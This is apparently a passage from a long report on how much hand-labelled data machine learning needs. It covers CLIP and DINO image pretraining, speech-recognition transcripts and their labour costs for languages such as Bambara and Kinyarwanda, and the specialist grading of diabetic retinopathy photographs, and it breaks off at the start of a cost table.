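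Mohri and colleagues found that the value of filtering web text depends on computing power. They compared a random sample of the web with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2% of the text. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when they used little computing power but the best when they used enough. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order. For the whole web collection, they estimate that leaving the text unfiltered would become the better choice at about 2,000 times the computing power of the largest training runs, so developers still have good reason to filter.

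That tolerance has a limit relevant to labels. A large model can learn to ignore shuffled text because it looks different from ordinary writing, but false statements in ordinary writing lack that signal. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it reads this often enough. In a small check of web pages on four subjects, they found that pages supporting the right answer to a test question outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

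## Learning from images without hand labels in CLIP and DINO

A language model can learn by predicting the next word, but a photograph has no such built-in target, so researchers have had to find other training signals. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images and the captions people had already put online with them. DINO, a family of models that Facebook (now Meta) began the same year, learns from images alone. Both are strong tests of whether deep learning needs annotators.

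### How CLIP learns from captions

For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 terms and took up to 20,000 pairs per term.

CLIP has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. A score called cosine similarity measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Training repeats four steps:

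1. Take a batch of 32,768 pictures and their captions.
2. Score every picture against every caption, which makes about 1.07 billion combinations.
3. Convert each picture's scores into probabilities and calculate the error from the probability given to its real caption. Do the same for each caption across all the pictures.
4. Adjust both networks to lower the error.

Suppose a batch has three pictures, and the model gives a picture of a dog a 50% probability of matching "my puppy at the beach", 30% for a caption about a bridge and 20% for one about a cake. The error is −ln 0.50, or 0.69. Training then moves the numbers representing the dog picture closer to those for the puppy caption and away from those for the other two. A supervised classifier uses the same formula, but with a fixed list of categories instead of captions.

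The CLIP team first tried to predict each image's caption word by word, which is hard because the text that accompanies similar images varies widely. Predicting the words in any order reached a given accuracy on ImageNet three times as fast, and matching whole captions to images was four times as fast as that.

To classify pictures with CLIP, a researcher puts each category's name into a sentence, such as "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet", and CLIP picks the sentence that best matches the picture. The extra words help because "boxer" alone could mean an athlete. On ImageNet, adding context and averaging over 80 wordings raised accuracy by almost five percentage points.

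CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet's validation images correctly without using any of the 1.28 million training labels. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a supervised network several years older, but the best model when CLIP was released scored 88.4%.

A similar system from 2017 had reached only 11.5%. CLIP had ten times as much data, but it also used a newer network design and probably over 1,000 times the computing power. When Radford and colleagues trained a version of CLIP on the older system's dataset, it matched the 11.5% within a day on one graphics card, so the improvement did not come from the new dataset alone.

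CLIP's advantage over supervised models was clearer on unfamiliar pictures. Networks trained on ImageNet do much worse on sketches and on photographs from other sources, and CLIP closed up to 75% of that gap. Training a simple classifier on top of CLIP with ImageNet's labels raised accuracy on ImageNet to 85.4% but slightly lowered average accuracy on seven other collections. Some of what a model learns from ImageNet's labels seems to apply only to ImageNet.

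CLIP did badly at recognising satellite images and lymph node tumours, and at counting objects. It identified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a basic statistical model working directly on the pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in the training data, so CLIP still needed relevant examples, even with a varied collection of captions.

### How DINO learns from pictures alone

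Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained DINO by comparing different parts of the same photograph. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes the standard version, which cuts two large crops and eight small ones from each photograph. A small crop can cover as little as 5% of the photograph. The program also changes the crops' colours and blurs some of them.

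The crops go to two networks of the same design, a "teacher" that receives only the large crops and a "student" that receives all of them. Each network outputs probabilities over thousands of categories that have no names or predefined meanings. Training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for a different crop of the same picture. If one crop shows a dog's ear and another shows the whole dog, the student can match the teacher only by detecting something the two crops have in common.

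Nobody trains the teacher separately. Its weights are a running average of the student's:

new teacher = 0.996 × old teacher + 0.004 × student

The weight on the teacher's previous parameters rises towards 1 during training, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. Caron and colleagues found that this averaged teacher performed better than the student throughout training, which made it a useful target for the student to match.

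DINO's two networks would match perfectly but learn nothing if they gave the same output for every picture. To prevent this, DINO corrects the teacher's output in two ways. It subtracts the average output so that no single category dominates, and it sharpens the probabilities so that they can't all be equal.

The researchers trained DINO on ImageNet's pictures without the labels, then froze it and used the labels to train a simple classifier on top. The best version scored 80.1%. CLIP's 76.2% is not comparable because CLIP used no ImageNet labels. With a similar classifier, CLIP reached 85.4%. In a fairer comparison, a small network scored 77.0% with DINO and 79.8% when trained on labels from the start. DINO also learned roughly where objects begin and end without being trained on object outlines.

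### DINOv3 against models trained on labels and captions

By 2023 this approach had caught up with open copies of CLIP. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) used a larger network and 142 million images, and added a task in which the student had to match the teacher's output for hidden parts of an image. With a simple classifier on top, it scored 86.5% on ImageNet, compared with 86.2% for OpenCLIP, which had learned from 2 billion captioned images.

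Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a network with 6.7 billion weights, six times as many as DINOv2, on about 1.7 billion pictures selected from Instagram and some smaller collections. During long training runs, the network kept getting better at recognising a picture's main subject but worse at telling which pixels belonged to it. To fix this, they trained the network to keep the similarities between all patches of a picture roughly the same as they were in an earlier version of the network.

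The table compares frozen networks, each with a simple classifier on top. The "Corrected labels" column uses the ImageNet labels that Beyer's group made in 2020. ObjectNet is a set of deliberately difficult photographs. The last column measures how well the predicted regions overlap with hand-drawn ones in the ADE20k dataset.

| Model | Learned from | ImageNet | Corrected labels | ObjectNet | Outlining |
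|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | Labels | 89.5 | 90.9 | 74.3 | not given |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 89.3 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 38.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 89.1 | 90.5 | 78.6 | 42.7 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures | 87.3 | 89.9 | 66.4 | 49.5 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures | 88.4 | 90.4 | 79.0 | 55.9 |

(This is a slightly modified version of DINOv2, tested on larger pictures, so its ImageNet score is not directly comparable with the 86.5% in its own paper. The test of ViT-22B also followed a slightly different procedure.)

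DINOv3 scores about a point lower than the caption-trained models on ImageNet, but the gap nearly disappears with the corrected labels. It is far better than those models at outlining objects, probably because captions often include an object's name but rarely indicate which pixels it occupies.

Siméoni and colleagues describe the rival models SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and ViT-22B as products of "massive human-annotated datasets", which is misleading. The first two learned from captions. ViT-22B learned from a larger version of Google's JFT-300M dataset, and an algorithm had made the labels in JFT-300M. None of the three clearly shows what paid annotators could achieve on the same scale.

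### How much human work remains

People wrote CLIP's captions too, though for other reasons. Even at ten seconds each, writing 400 million captions would take 1.1 million hours, about 12 times the estimate for labelling ImageNet, and would cost $13 million at $12 an hour. Captions used this way are weak labels, and researchers disagree about what to call the method. Radford and colleagues list four similar projects whose makers described them as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised, respectively.

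Models trained on unchecked captions also learn the prejudices in them. In one test, CLIP put 14.4% of photographs of Black people's faces into non-human categories, compared with less than 8% for any other group.

CLIP was not independent of ImageNet either. The search terms used to collect its training images included all of WordNet's categories, from which ImageNet drew its own, so CLIP had probably seen captioned examples of most things in the ImageNet test. The researchers also repeatedly checked its performance on large labelled validation sets while developing it.

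DINOv2 relies more on ImageNet than the phrase "without supervision" in its subtitle suggests. About 14 million of its 142 million training images came directly from ImageNet, and software picked another 98 million because they resembled ImageNet images, for a combined 79% of the total. Training didn't use the labels, but it benefited from the annotators' earlier work removing bad search results.

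Oquab and colleagues measured the benefit of carefully selecting training pictures by training the same network on 142 million unselected web pictures. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 83.3% on ImageNet and from 82.3% to 68.0% at identifying plant and animal species, while the outlining score rose slightly, from 47.7 to 48.5. The method therefore still works without careful selection, but much less well on some tasks.

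DINOv3 also relies on existing datasets. Some of its training images were chosen for their similarity to images in those datasets, and a tenth of its training batches came entirely from the ImageNet competition set. In a shorter experiment, training on unselected Instagram images gave 84.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.2% for the main selected collection.

Using DINOv3 for a particular task usually also takes labels. It scores 88.4% on ImageNet with a classifier trained on all 1.28 million labels. To detect objects in COCO, the researchers left DINOv3 unchanged and trained a detector on top of it with boxes from COCO and another labelled dataset. But labels now determine far fewer of the weights. One set-up in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) trained about 2.1 million weights on labelled X-rays and left DINOv3's 6.7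 billion unchanged.

### Accuracy with 1% or 10% of the labels

In *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) tested how many labels pretraining saves, using a method called SimCLRv2. SimCLRv2 resembles CLIP but matches two distorted copies of the same picture instead of a picture and its caption. They pretrained networks on all of the competition's training pictures without labels, then fine-tuned them on some or all of the labels.

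| Network | 1% of labels | 10% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 12.3% | 52.0% | 76.6% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 57.9% | 68.4% | 76.3% |
| Largest network, no pretraining | not given | not given | 80.5% |
| Largest network, pretrained | 74.9% | 80.1% | 83.1% |

One per cent of the labels is 12,811, or about 13 per category. At ImageNet's estimated wages, these would cost between $77 and $2,300, compared with $7,700 to $230,000 for the full set. With a tenth of the labels, the largest pretrained network came within half a point of the same network trained on all the labels without pretraining.

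Pretraining also made additional labels less useful. Without it, increasing the share of labels used from 10% to 100% cut ResNet-50's error by 51%, the same reduction that Hestness and colleagues had measured on ImageNet. For the largest pretrained network, the reduction was only 15%, partly because its error was already closer to the minimum, which wrong labels help to set. Still, someone buying labels for a good pretrained network gets most of the value from the first few thousand.

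The fine-tuned network can then label the remaining pictures. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on these labels and reached 73.9% accuracy, using only 1% of the human labels. According to *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025), extra unlabelled pictures still help with newer pretrained models, but they require a method designed for those models.

Most projects would probably save less than this. The "unlabelled" pictures came from ImageNet, where annotators had already selected each one to show one of 1,000 categories. A company starting with random photographs would not have that advantage.

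CLIP's results offer another way to measure the saving. On ImageNet, CLIP given the category names did as well as a classifier trained on its features with 16 labelled pictures per category, or 16,000 in all. Across a wider group of datasets, the median number of labelled pictures the classifier needed to match CLIP was 5.4 per category, with a range from less than one to 184.

### The case that annotators remain indispensable

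In 2021 Emam and colleagues at Scale AI argued that human annotation "remains indispensable", though they accepted that self-supervised learning could dramatically reduce the number of labels needed. They pointed to earlier studies which found that self-supervision made models more robust but did not substantially improve accuracy when labels were plentiful. They also noted that the usual workflow still ended with fine-tuning on labelled data. Scale AI had a commercial interest in this conclusion.

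The first reason already looked doubtful because, a year earlier, SimCLRv2 had raised the largest network's accuracy from 80.5% to 83.1% when every label was available, although it had not improved ResNet-50's. DINOv3 has since weakened that reason further by nearly matching the best label-trained model on ImageNet and beating it on ObjectNet.

Fine-tuning the whole network is now often optional, since it added only about two percentage points to DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet. But DINO's categories have no names, so someone has to use labels or captions to connect them to words or diagnoses. Researchers also need labelled test data to check whether any of these models work.

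Developers still use human labels where they have them. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) compares thirteen pretrained image networks, including C-RADIOv4, which learned by imitating DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and SAM 3. Through them, it draws on unlabelled images, captions, and outlines that annotators helped to make.

Calling hand labels indispensable is therefore about right for defining a task and testing the result, but too strong for pretraining. Even defining and testing a task can take few labels. *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses DINOv3 to outline structures in medical scans from only a few examples, though someone with the right training still has to annotate them.

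## Speech recognition and the hours of transcribed speech it needs

Like image recognition, speech recognition has moved from paid labels towards captions and unlabelled data, but its labels are transcripts, which take longer to make than image labels. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) puts professional transcription of English at three to six hours of work per hour of audio, or $90 to $180 at American prices.

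Researchers usually measure accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a machine's transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "please call me back at ten" and the program writes "please call Mia back ten", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the error rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. The rate can exceed 100% if the program adds many words.

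### The recordings behind Deep Speech

Older speech recognisers passed a recording through a series of separately engineered stages, including a dictionary of how each word sounds. In 2014 a team at Baidu replaced most of those stages with one neural network that turns sound into letters. Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, list the transcribed recordings they had:

| Collection | Kind of speech | Hours | Speakers |
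|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | Read aloud | 80 | 280 |
| Switchboard | Conversation | 300 | 4,000 |
| Fisher | Conversation | 2,000 | 23,000 |
| Baidu's own | Read aloud | 5,000 | 9,600 |

The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data to researchers, published the first three. Baidu collected the fourth because few public collections were large enough.

About 69% of these hours were read speech, which avoids most of the cost of transcription because the text being read serves as the label. Baidu still had to find 9,600 people to read aloud, and people speak more evenly when they read than when they talk.

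The team also made new training examples from its existing transcripts by mixing background noise into clean recordings. It played loud noise through headphones to some readers, because people change their voices in noisy places. A separate language model, built from 220 million phrases of ordinary text, corrected spellings such as "bostin". Annotators did not have to mark when each word began, because the training method adds up the probabilities of all the possible timings.

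Deep Speech had an error rate of 16.0% on a standard test of telephone conversations, the best published result at the time. On Baidu's own test of noisy speech, its error rate was 19.1%, compared with 30.5% for the best commercial system.

### From 120 hours to 12,000

A year later the team had 11,940 hours of transcribed English. It had added 960 hours of audiobooks from LibriSpeech, a free collection, and another 3,600 hours from Baidu. The added Baidu data began as long recordings with unreliable transcripts, a form of weak label. Software cut the recordings into short clips and matched each clip to its words. Crowdworkers then transcribed several thousand clips, which the team used to train a filter for bad matches. Filtering reduced the error in the transcripts from 17% to 5% and kept more than half of the clips.

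Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, trained a network with 68 million weights on random samples of the whole collection.

| Hours of transcribed speech | Error, ordinary recordings | Error, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

On ordinary recordings, the first tenfold increase in transcribed speech cut the error by 53% and the second by 39%. Amodei and colleagues describe the curve as a power law in which each tenfold increase cuts the error by about 40%, but under a power law the two cuts would be equal.

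A floor on the error, below which more data can't reduce it, would explain the slowdown. If the floor is 5.6 points and each tenfold increase in data removes 65% of the error above it, the resulting curve passes through the measurements at 120, 1,200 and 12,000 hours and comes within 0.1 points of the other two. The error at 120,000 hours would then be 6.6%, compared with 5.2% if it fell by another 39%. Hestness and colleagues later assumed a power law when they projected a 33-fold increase in data for speech, so a floor like this would have made their target harder to reach.

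The floor depends partly on the network. A slightly different one with 100 million weights reached 7.73% on the same recordings, so some of the slowdown came from keeping the smaller network while the data grew.

The first tenfold increase took 1,080 extra hours of speech and lowered the error by 15.4 points, or one point for every 70 hours. The second took 10,800 extra hours and lowered it by 5.3 points, or one point for about every 2,000 hours. At the American rates for professional transcription, each point would have cost $6,300 to $12,600 in the first increase and $182,000 to $364,000 in the second. Baidu's actual bill was probably lower, because much of the speech was read aloud.

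Better network design could replace much of that data. In another experiment, the team kept the network at 38 million weights but arranged them in more layers and added a method that stabilises training. The error fell from 13.55% to 9.52%, about as much as it fell when the training data grew from 1,200 to 6,000 hours of speech. This is further evidence against the strong claim about datasets, at least for speech in 2015.

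Amodei and colleagues paid crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk to transcribe their test recordings. Two people transcribed each clip, and only the better attempt counted. A typical clip lasted five seconds and took 27 seconds to transcribe, or 5.4 hours of work per hour of audio. Their system, Deep Speech 2, beat the crowdworkers on three of four tests of read speech. But on recordings from buses, cafés and streets, its error rate was 21.8%, compared with 11.8% for the crowdworkers.

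### Learning from untranscribed audio and web captions

In 2020 researchers at Facebook introduced wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised model that learns from recordings without transcripts. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, describe the procedure:

1. The network divides the recording into overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds, starting one every 20 milliseconds, and turns each into a list of numbers.
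2. The training program hides some stretches of these slices.
3. For each hidden slice, the network has to pick the real one from a line-up that also contains 100 decoys from other hidden parts of the same recording.
4. The training program calculates the error from the probability given to the real slice, with the same formula as for CLIP.

wav2vec 2.0 first learns from untranscribed speech which sounds tend to follow which. Researchers then fine-tune it on transcribed speech to teach it how those sounds are written. With only ten minutes of transcribed English and the addition of a language model, it transcribed more than nine in ten words correctly on audiobooks.

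Ten minutes of transcribed speech is far too little for most languages. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025) tested XLS-R, a version of wav2vec 2.0 pretrained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. After fine-tuning on one hour of transcribed speech, and without a language model, XLS-R had an error rate of 100% in four of 12 African languages. The lowest was 39%, in Afrikaans. With 50 hours, the error rate in Afrikaans fell to 2.8%.

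OpenAI instead trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of web audio that already came with transcripts or captions, 57 times as much as Deep Speech 2 used. As with CLIP's captions, other people had written this text for their own reasons. Professional transcribers would have needed between 2 million and 4 million hours to produce that much text, at a cost of $61 million to $122 million.

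Whisper works in many languages without fine-tuning. In *Speech LLMs in Low-Resource Scenarios*, Fong, Matassoni and Brutti (2025) report that its large version had error rates of 4.7% and 6.5% on two Italian tests. But the web has very little captioned speech in most languages. According to Nahabwe and colleagues, Whisper's original training data included only about 5.4 hours of Swahili, which has tens of millions of speakers. Whisper also sometimes outputs words during silence or repeats a phrase over and over.

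### Speech recognition in 2026

The best systems now make far fewer mistakes than either of these. In September 2026 the Chinese company StepFun ranked first on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with an error rate of 1.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). In December, Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* announced a model with an average error rate of 4.5% across 64 languages. The model costs $0.10 per hour of audio, roughly a thousandth of what a professional transcriber charges for English.

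Speech recognition on ordinary devices has improved too. Deep Speech 2 had error rates of 5.3% and 13.3% on the easier and harder halves of the LibriSpeech test. Apple's current built-in recogniser, running on a laptop, had rates of 2.1% and 4.6% in Inscribe's *Apple's New Speech API vs Whisper* (2026).

New transcripts are still valuable for kinds of speech that existing ones cover poorly, even in English. Most recordings are of adults, so recognisers do badly with children. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* assembled the largest collection of transcribed English child speech for training open models, then ran a competition using it. The resulting word-recognition model made about half as many errors as the leading open alternatives. It still got 31% of words wrong for children aged three and four, compared with 5% for those aged 12 and over.

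Word error rates can also hide differences that matter to users, because they count every word equally. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) compared Whisper with a model from Nvidia on workplace recordings full of phone numbers, file names and similar details. Both had error rates near 10%, but Whisper got 87% of those details right and Nvidia's model got 79%.

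### How many hours a new language needs

Developers can build a speech recogniser for a language with few transcripts by fine-tuning Whisper or a similar model. Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) did this for Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*. They used recordings about health, government, finance, education and farming, and tested every version on the same 1,000 recordings.

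| Hours of transcribed Kinyarwanda | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.41% |
| 1 | 47.63% |
| 50 | 12.51% |
| 100 | 10.90% |
| 200 | 9.82% |
| 500 | 8.24% |
| 1,000 | 7.65% |
| 1,400 | 7.14% |

Training Whisper further on one hour of transcribed speech made its word error rate slightly worse. The share of wrong letters fell from 25% to 17%, but many words still contained a mistake. With fifty hours, its output was useful as a draft for a person to correct. Deep Speech 2, which was trained from scratch, had needed about 1,200 hours of English to reach a similar error rate. The languages and tests differ, so this comparison is only a rough measure of how much Whisper's earlier training reduced the need for transcribed speech.

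After that, adding transcribed speech reduces the error more slowly than it did for Deep Speech 2. Going from 100 to 1,000 hours cut the error by 30%. Pretraining had also reduced how much image networks gained from more labelled data.

These results came from recordings with little background noise, and Akera and colleagues warn that real use would be harder. Nahabwe and colleagues got much worse results in the same language. Their version of Whisper still had an error rate of 32% with 200 hours of Kinyarwanda. They used different recordings and a much smaller model, with 244 million weights instead of 1.55 billion. A team that budgeted for 200 hours based on the first study could get a much higher error rate than it expected.

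The same number of hours of transcribed speech also improves recognition more in some languages than in others. The benchmark by Nahabwe and colleagues compared four pretrained models on languages including Swahili and Luganda, a major language of Uganda. Of these models, W2v-BERT and Meta's MMS, like XLS-R, had learned mainly from untranscribed speech.

| Model | Swahili, 50 hours | Swahili, 200 hours | Cut | Luganda, 50 hours | Luganda, 200 hours | Cut |
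|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 26.4% | 16.1% | 39% | 49.7% | 40.5% | 18% |
| Whisper (small) | 28.2% | 17.2% | 39% | 30.1% | 20.5% | 32% |
| W2v-BERT | 24.5% | 18.9% | 23% | 44.3% | 39.8% | 10% |
| MMS | 21.6% | 21.0% | 3% | 48.5% | 42.7% | 12% |

Swahili gained more than Luganda with three of the models, but less with MMS. MMS was the best of the four for Swahili with 50 hours of transcribed speech and the worst with 200. The best model in a small trial may therefore not remain the best as more transcripts are added.

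Plain text can reduce errors more than extra transcripts do. Nahabwe and colleagues built a simple language model from 9 million words of written Luganda and used it to correct the recognisers' output. With the language model, W2v-BERT had an error rate of 38.2% after one hour of transcribed speech, slightly better than the 39.8% it reached with 200 hours and no language model. But for Bemba, a Zambian language, the same method raised XLS-R's error rate from 42% to 59% at 100 hours, probably because the written text was too unlike the conversations in the recordings.

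Transcripts in a related language also help. Fong and colleagues connected Whisper's sound-processing layers to a language model through a small trainable network. The error rate was 14.0% with 10 hours of Italian and 9.2% with 50 hours. When they first trained the connecting network on 200 hours of Spanish, the error rate with 10 hours of Italian fell to 8.6%. Without the Spanish, the combined system needed 100 to 200 hours of Italian to match Whisper alone. Even then, it matched Whisper only on recordings from the same collection, and made more than twice as many errors as Whisper on another Italian test.

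### Which hours to transcribe

Amodei and colleagues suspected in 2015 that the variety of speakers, microphones and surroundings mattered as much as the number of hours, but they lacked the information to test this. Muchai, Chege and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages*, provide some evidence from Kikuyu, a Kenyan language. They fine-tuned models on 200 hours of general speech, then added 38 hours about farming. For Phi-4, a Microsoft language model that accepts speech, the extra hours cut the share of wrong letters in farming recordings by up to 83%. Judging from their learning curves, another 38 hours of general speech would have gained less than one percentage point.

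The benefit did not extend to every model. MMS improved on farming recordings from the same source as the new training data, but its letter error rate rose from 32% to 56% on a second farming collection. Muchai and colleagues fine-tuned only a small part of MMS, and the model may have learned features specific to the first collection.

They also looked for the point where more general speech stopped helping. Across six African languages, MMS improved by only 0.7 points between 150 and 450 hours. Phi-4 kept improving in five of the languages up to 300 hours but got worse in Swahili, and the average gain was not statistically significant.

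The quality of the transcripts also matters, not just the number of hours. Akera and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on 270 hours of Kikuyu and examined the 2,187 test recordings on which it did worst. They attribute 39% of these failures to noisy or unclear reference transcripts. That figure is uncertain because software assigned the causes by simple rules. One rule flagged any very short transcript on which the model had a high error rate, so the 39% probably includes some of the model's own mistakes.

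### Omnilingual ASR and its 1,600 languages

In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, which covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recogniser had supported before. Keren and colleagues pretrained it with the wav2vec 2.0 method on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech. They report fine-tuning it on a total of 120,710 hours of transcribed speech, although the parts they list add up to about 178,000 hours.

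Most of the transcripts already existed. To fill gaps, Meta paid for 3,350 hours of new recordings and transcripts in 348 languages, an average of about ten hours each. Native speakers were recorded answering questions such as whether a few close friends are better than many acquaintances. Some speakers were not comfortable writing their own language, so typists produced their transcripts, or one person wrote them by hand and another typed them.

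The results depend heavily on how much transcribed speech each language had. The table shows how many languages had fewer than 10% of letters wrong.

| Transcribed speech | Languages tested | Under 10% of letters wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 | 95% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 | 95% |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 | 36% |

The ten-hour threshold is based on an easy standard, the percentage of letters a system gets wrong. One wrong letter makes the whole word wrong, so word error rates are much higher. In the benchmark by Nahabwe and colleagues, XLS-R trained on 50 hours of speech got about 10% of letters wrong in both Swahili and Luganda, but 26% of words wrong in Swahili and 50% in Luganda. Many of the test recordings for Omnilingual ASR's rarer languages also come from only a few speakers.

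Omnilingual ASR got an average of 5.6% of letters wrong on the 81 languages that both it and Whisper cover in one test, against 22.6% for Whisper. Whisper did slightly better on another test of eight languages with plentiful data, at 2.0% against 2.4%.

One version can attempt to transcribe a language it has never trained on if a user supplies a few recordings with transcripts. In a test on 32 languages left out of training, the letter error rate was 14.4% with ten examples, compared with 26.3% for the best model that received none. In German, one of the 32 languages, the models wrote "nächstes" (next) as "nekstes", close to how it sounds, when they had no examples, and spelled it correctly when they did.

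### The labour behind each further point

Diarra and colleagues measured how long transcription takes in Bambara, a language of Mali that many people speak but few read or write. Ten transcribers spent 25 days correcting an existing recogniser's drafts of 53.6 hours of spontaneous speech. Diarra and colleagues put the labour at 36 hours per hour of speech, assuming eight-hour days, though their figures work out closer to 37. Three of the transcribers averaged about 30 hours when they worked under supervision in an office.

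That is five to twelve times the usual rate for English. All nine transcribers who answered a survey had degrees, but six had studied written Bambara for less than three years, because Malian schools teach in French. They had to work out how to spell what they heard and cope with differences between dialects. Power cuts and poor internet connections slowed the work at home.

The drafts probably saved time. An earlier Bambara project took about 600 hours to transcribe ten hours of audio. That project also used different software and full-length recordings, so the drafts may not explain the whole difference. Baidu's shortcut of recording people as they read aloud is hard to use here because it requires many speakers who can read the language fluently.

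Combining the Bambara labour rate with the Kinyarwanda learning curve gives a rough estimate of the work needed to gain each percentage point of accuracy.

| Hours of transcribed speech | Points gained | Hours of speech per point | Hours of labour per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 35.1 | 1.4 | 42–50 |
| 50 to 100 | 1.6 | 31 | 930–1,120 |
| 100 to 200 | 1.1 | 93 | 2,800–3,300 |
| 200 to 500 | 1.6 | 190 | 5,700–6,800 |
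| 500 to 1,000 | 0.6 | 850 | 25,000–31,000 |
| 1,000 to 1,400 | 0.5 | 780 | 24,000–28,000 |

Transcribing the first 50 hours of speech would take 1,500 to 1,800 hours of labour, about a month for a team of ten. Between 500 and 1,000 hours of speech, each one-point improvement would take one person 13 to 15 years of full-time work. At the English rate of three to six hours of labour per hour of speech, the same improvement would take 2,500 to 5,100 hours. The last row shows slightly less labour per point than the row before it, but with only 1,000 test recordings, a difference that small could be chance.

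The estimate assumes that a language as slow to transcribe as Bambara would follow Kinyarwanda's curve. Spontaneous speech is harder to recognise than the clean Kinyarwanda recordings, so the error would probably be higher at every number of hours, and the curve might also have a different shape. The estimate also assumes that the transcripts are equally reliable in both languages and leaves out the cost of recording.

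It also assumes a constant labour rate. The team could retrain the recogniser as it went, as Meta did with SAM, and better drafts should need fewer corrections. The figures in the later rows would then be too high, though nobody has measured by how much for Bambara.

The little direct evidence from Bambara also suggests that the first percentage points of error reduction take little labour. In the benchmark by Nahabwe and colleagues, increasing the transcribed speech from 10 to 20 hours cut MMS's error from 38% to 19%. At 30 to 36 hours of labour per hour of speech, each percentage point of that reduction would have taken 16 to 19 hours of work.

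Transcribing speech costs even more when the language has no established writing system, because trained linguists have to write down the sounds phonetically. This takes between 30 minutes and two hours for each minute of speech, so 50 hours of speech would take 1,500 to 6,000 hours of a linguist's time.

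## Diabetic eye disease and 128,000 photographs graded by specialists

Finding disease in a photograph of the retina takes medical training, just as transcribing Bambara takes the ability to write the language. The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and diabetes can damage its small blood vessels. About 30% of people with diabetes have this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Doctors can often save a patient's sight if they find the damage early, but many countries have too few specialists to check everyone. Google Research's *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease* gives this shortage as a reason for automating the work.

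Graders place each photograph on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, the stage at which abnormal new vessels grow. Researchers call the disease "referable" if it is moderate or worse, or if there are signs of swelling at the centre of the retina, because these patients need to see a specialist. A microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel wall, appears as a red dot and counts as mild, but one small bleed that looks much the same can make the case moderate. Few crowdworkers could tell microaneurysms and small bleeds apart, or distinguish them from dust on the camera lens, which can also resemble disease.

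### Half a million grades

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) assembled 128,175 photographs from American screening sites and three Indian eye hospitals for *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*. Between May and December 2015, 54 American ophthalmologists (eye doctors) and final-year trainees between them gave each photograph three to seven grades. They gave about 528,000 grades in all, an average of 9,774 per person, though half of them gave about 2,000 or fewer and one gave 62,508.

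Training first on ImageNet improved the network's results, so the medical system also relied on labels from Mechanical Turk workers. Gulshan and colleagues tested it on two other sets of photographs, taking the majority view of seven or eight ophthalmologists as the correct answer. Sensitivity is the share of referable cases that the network flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. Lowering the score needed to flag a case raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so the researchers reported results at two thresholds.

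| Test set | Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS-1, 9,963 American photographs | Few false alarms | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| EyePACS-1 | Few missed cases | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Messidor-2, 1,748 French photographs | Few false alarms | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Messidor-2 | Few missed cases | 96.1% | 93.9% |

In the American test set, 7.8% of the gradable photographs showed referable disease. At that rate, the more sensitive setting would detect 76 of the 78 cases in 1,000 gradable photographs and raise 61 false alarms. An earlier system had reached a similar sensitivity of 96.8% on Messidor-2, but its specificity was only 59.4%.

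### What the grades would have cost

Gulshan and colleagues do not report what the graders were paid or how long they took. The table uses $183 an hour, the average for American radiologists, as a stand-in for ophthalmologists' pay.

| Seconds per grade | Hours of work | Cost |
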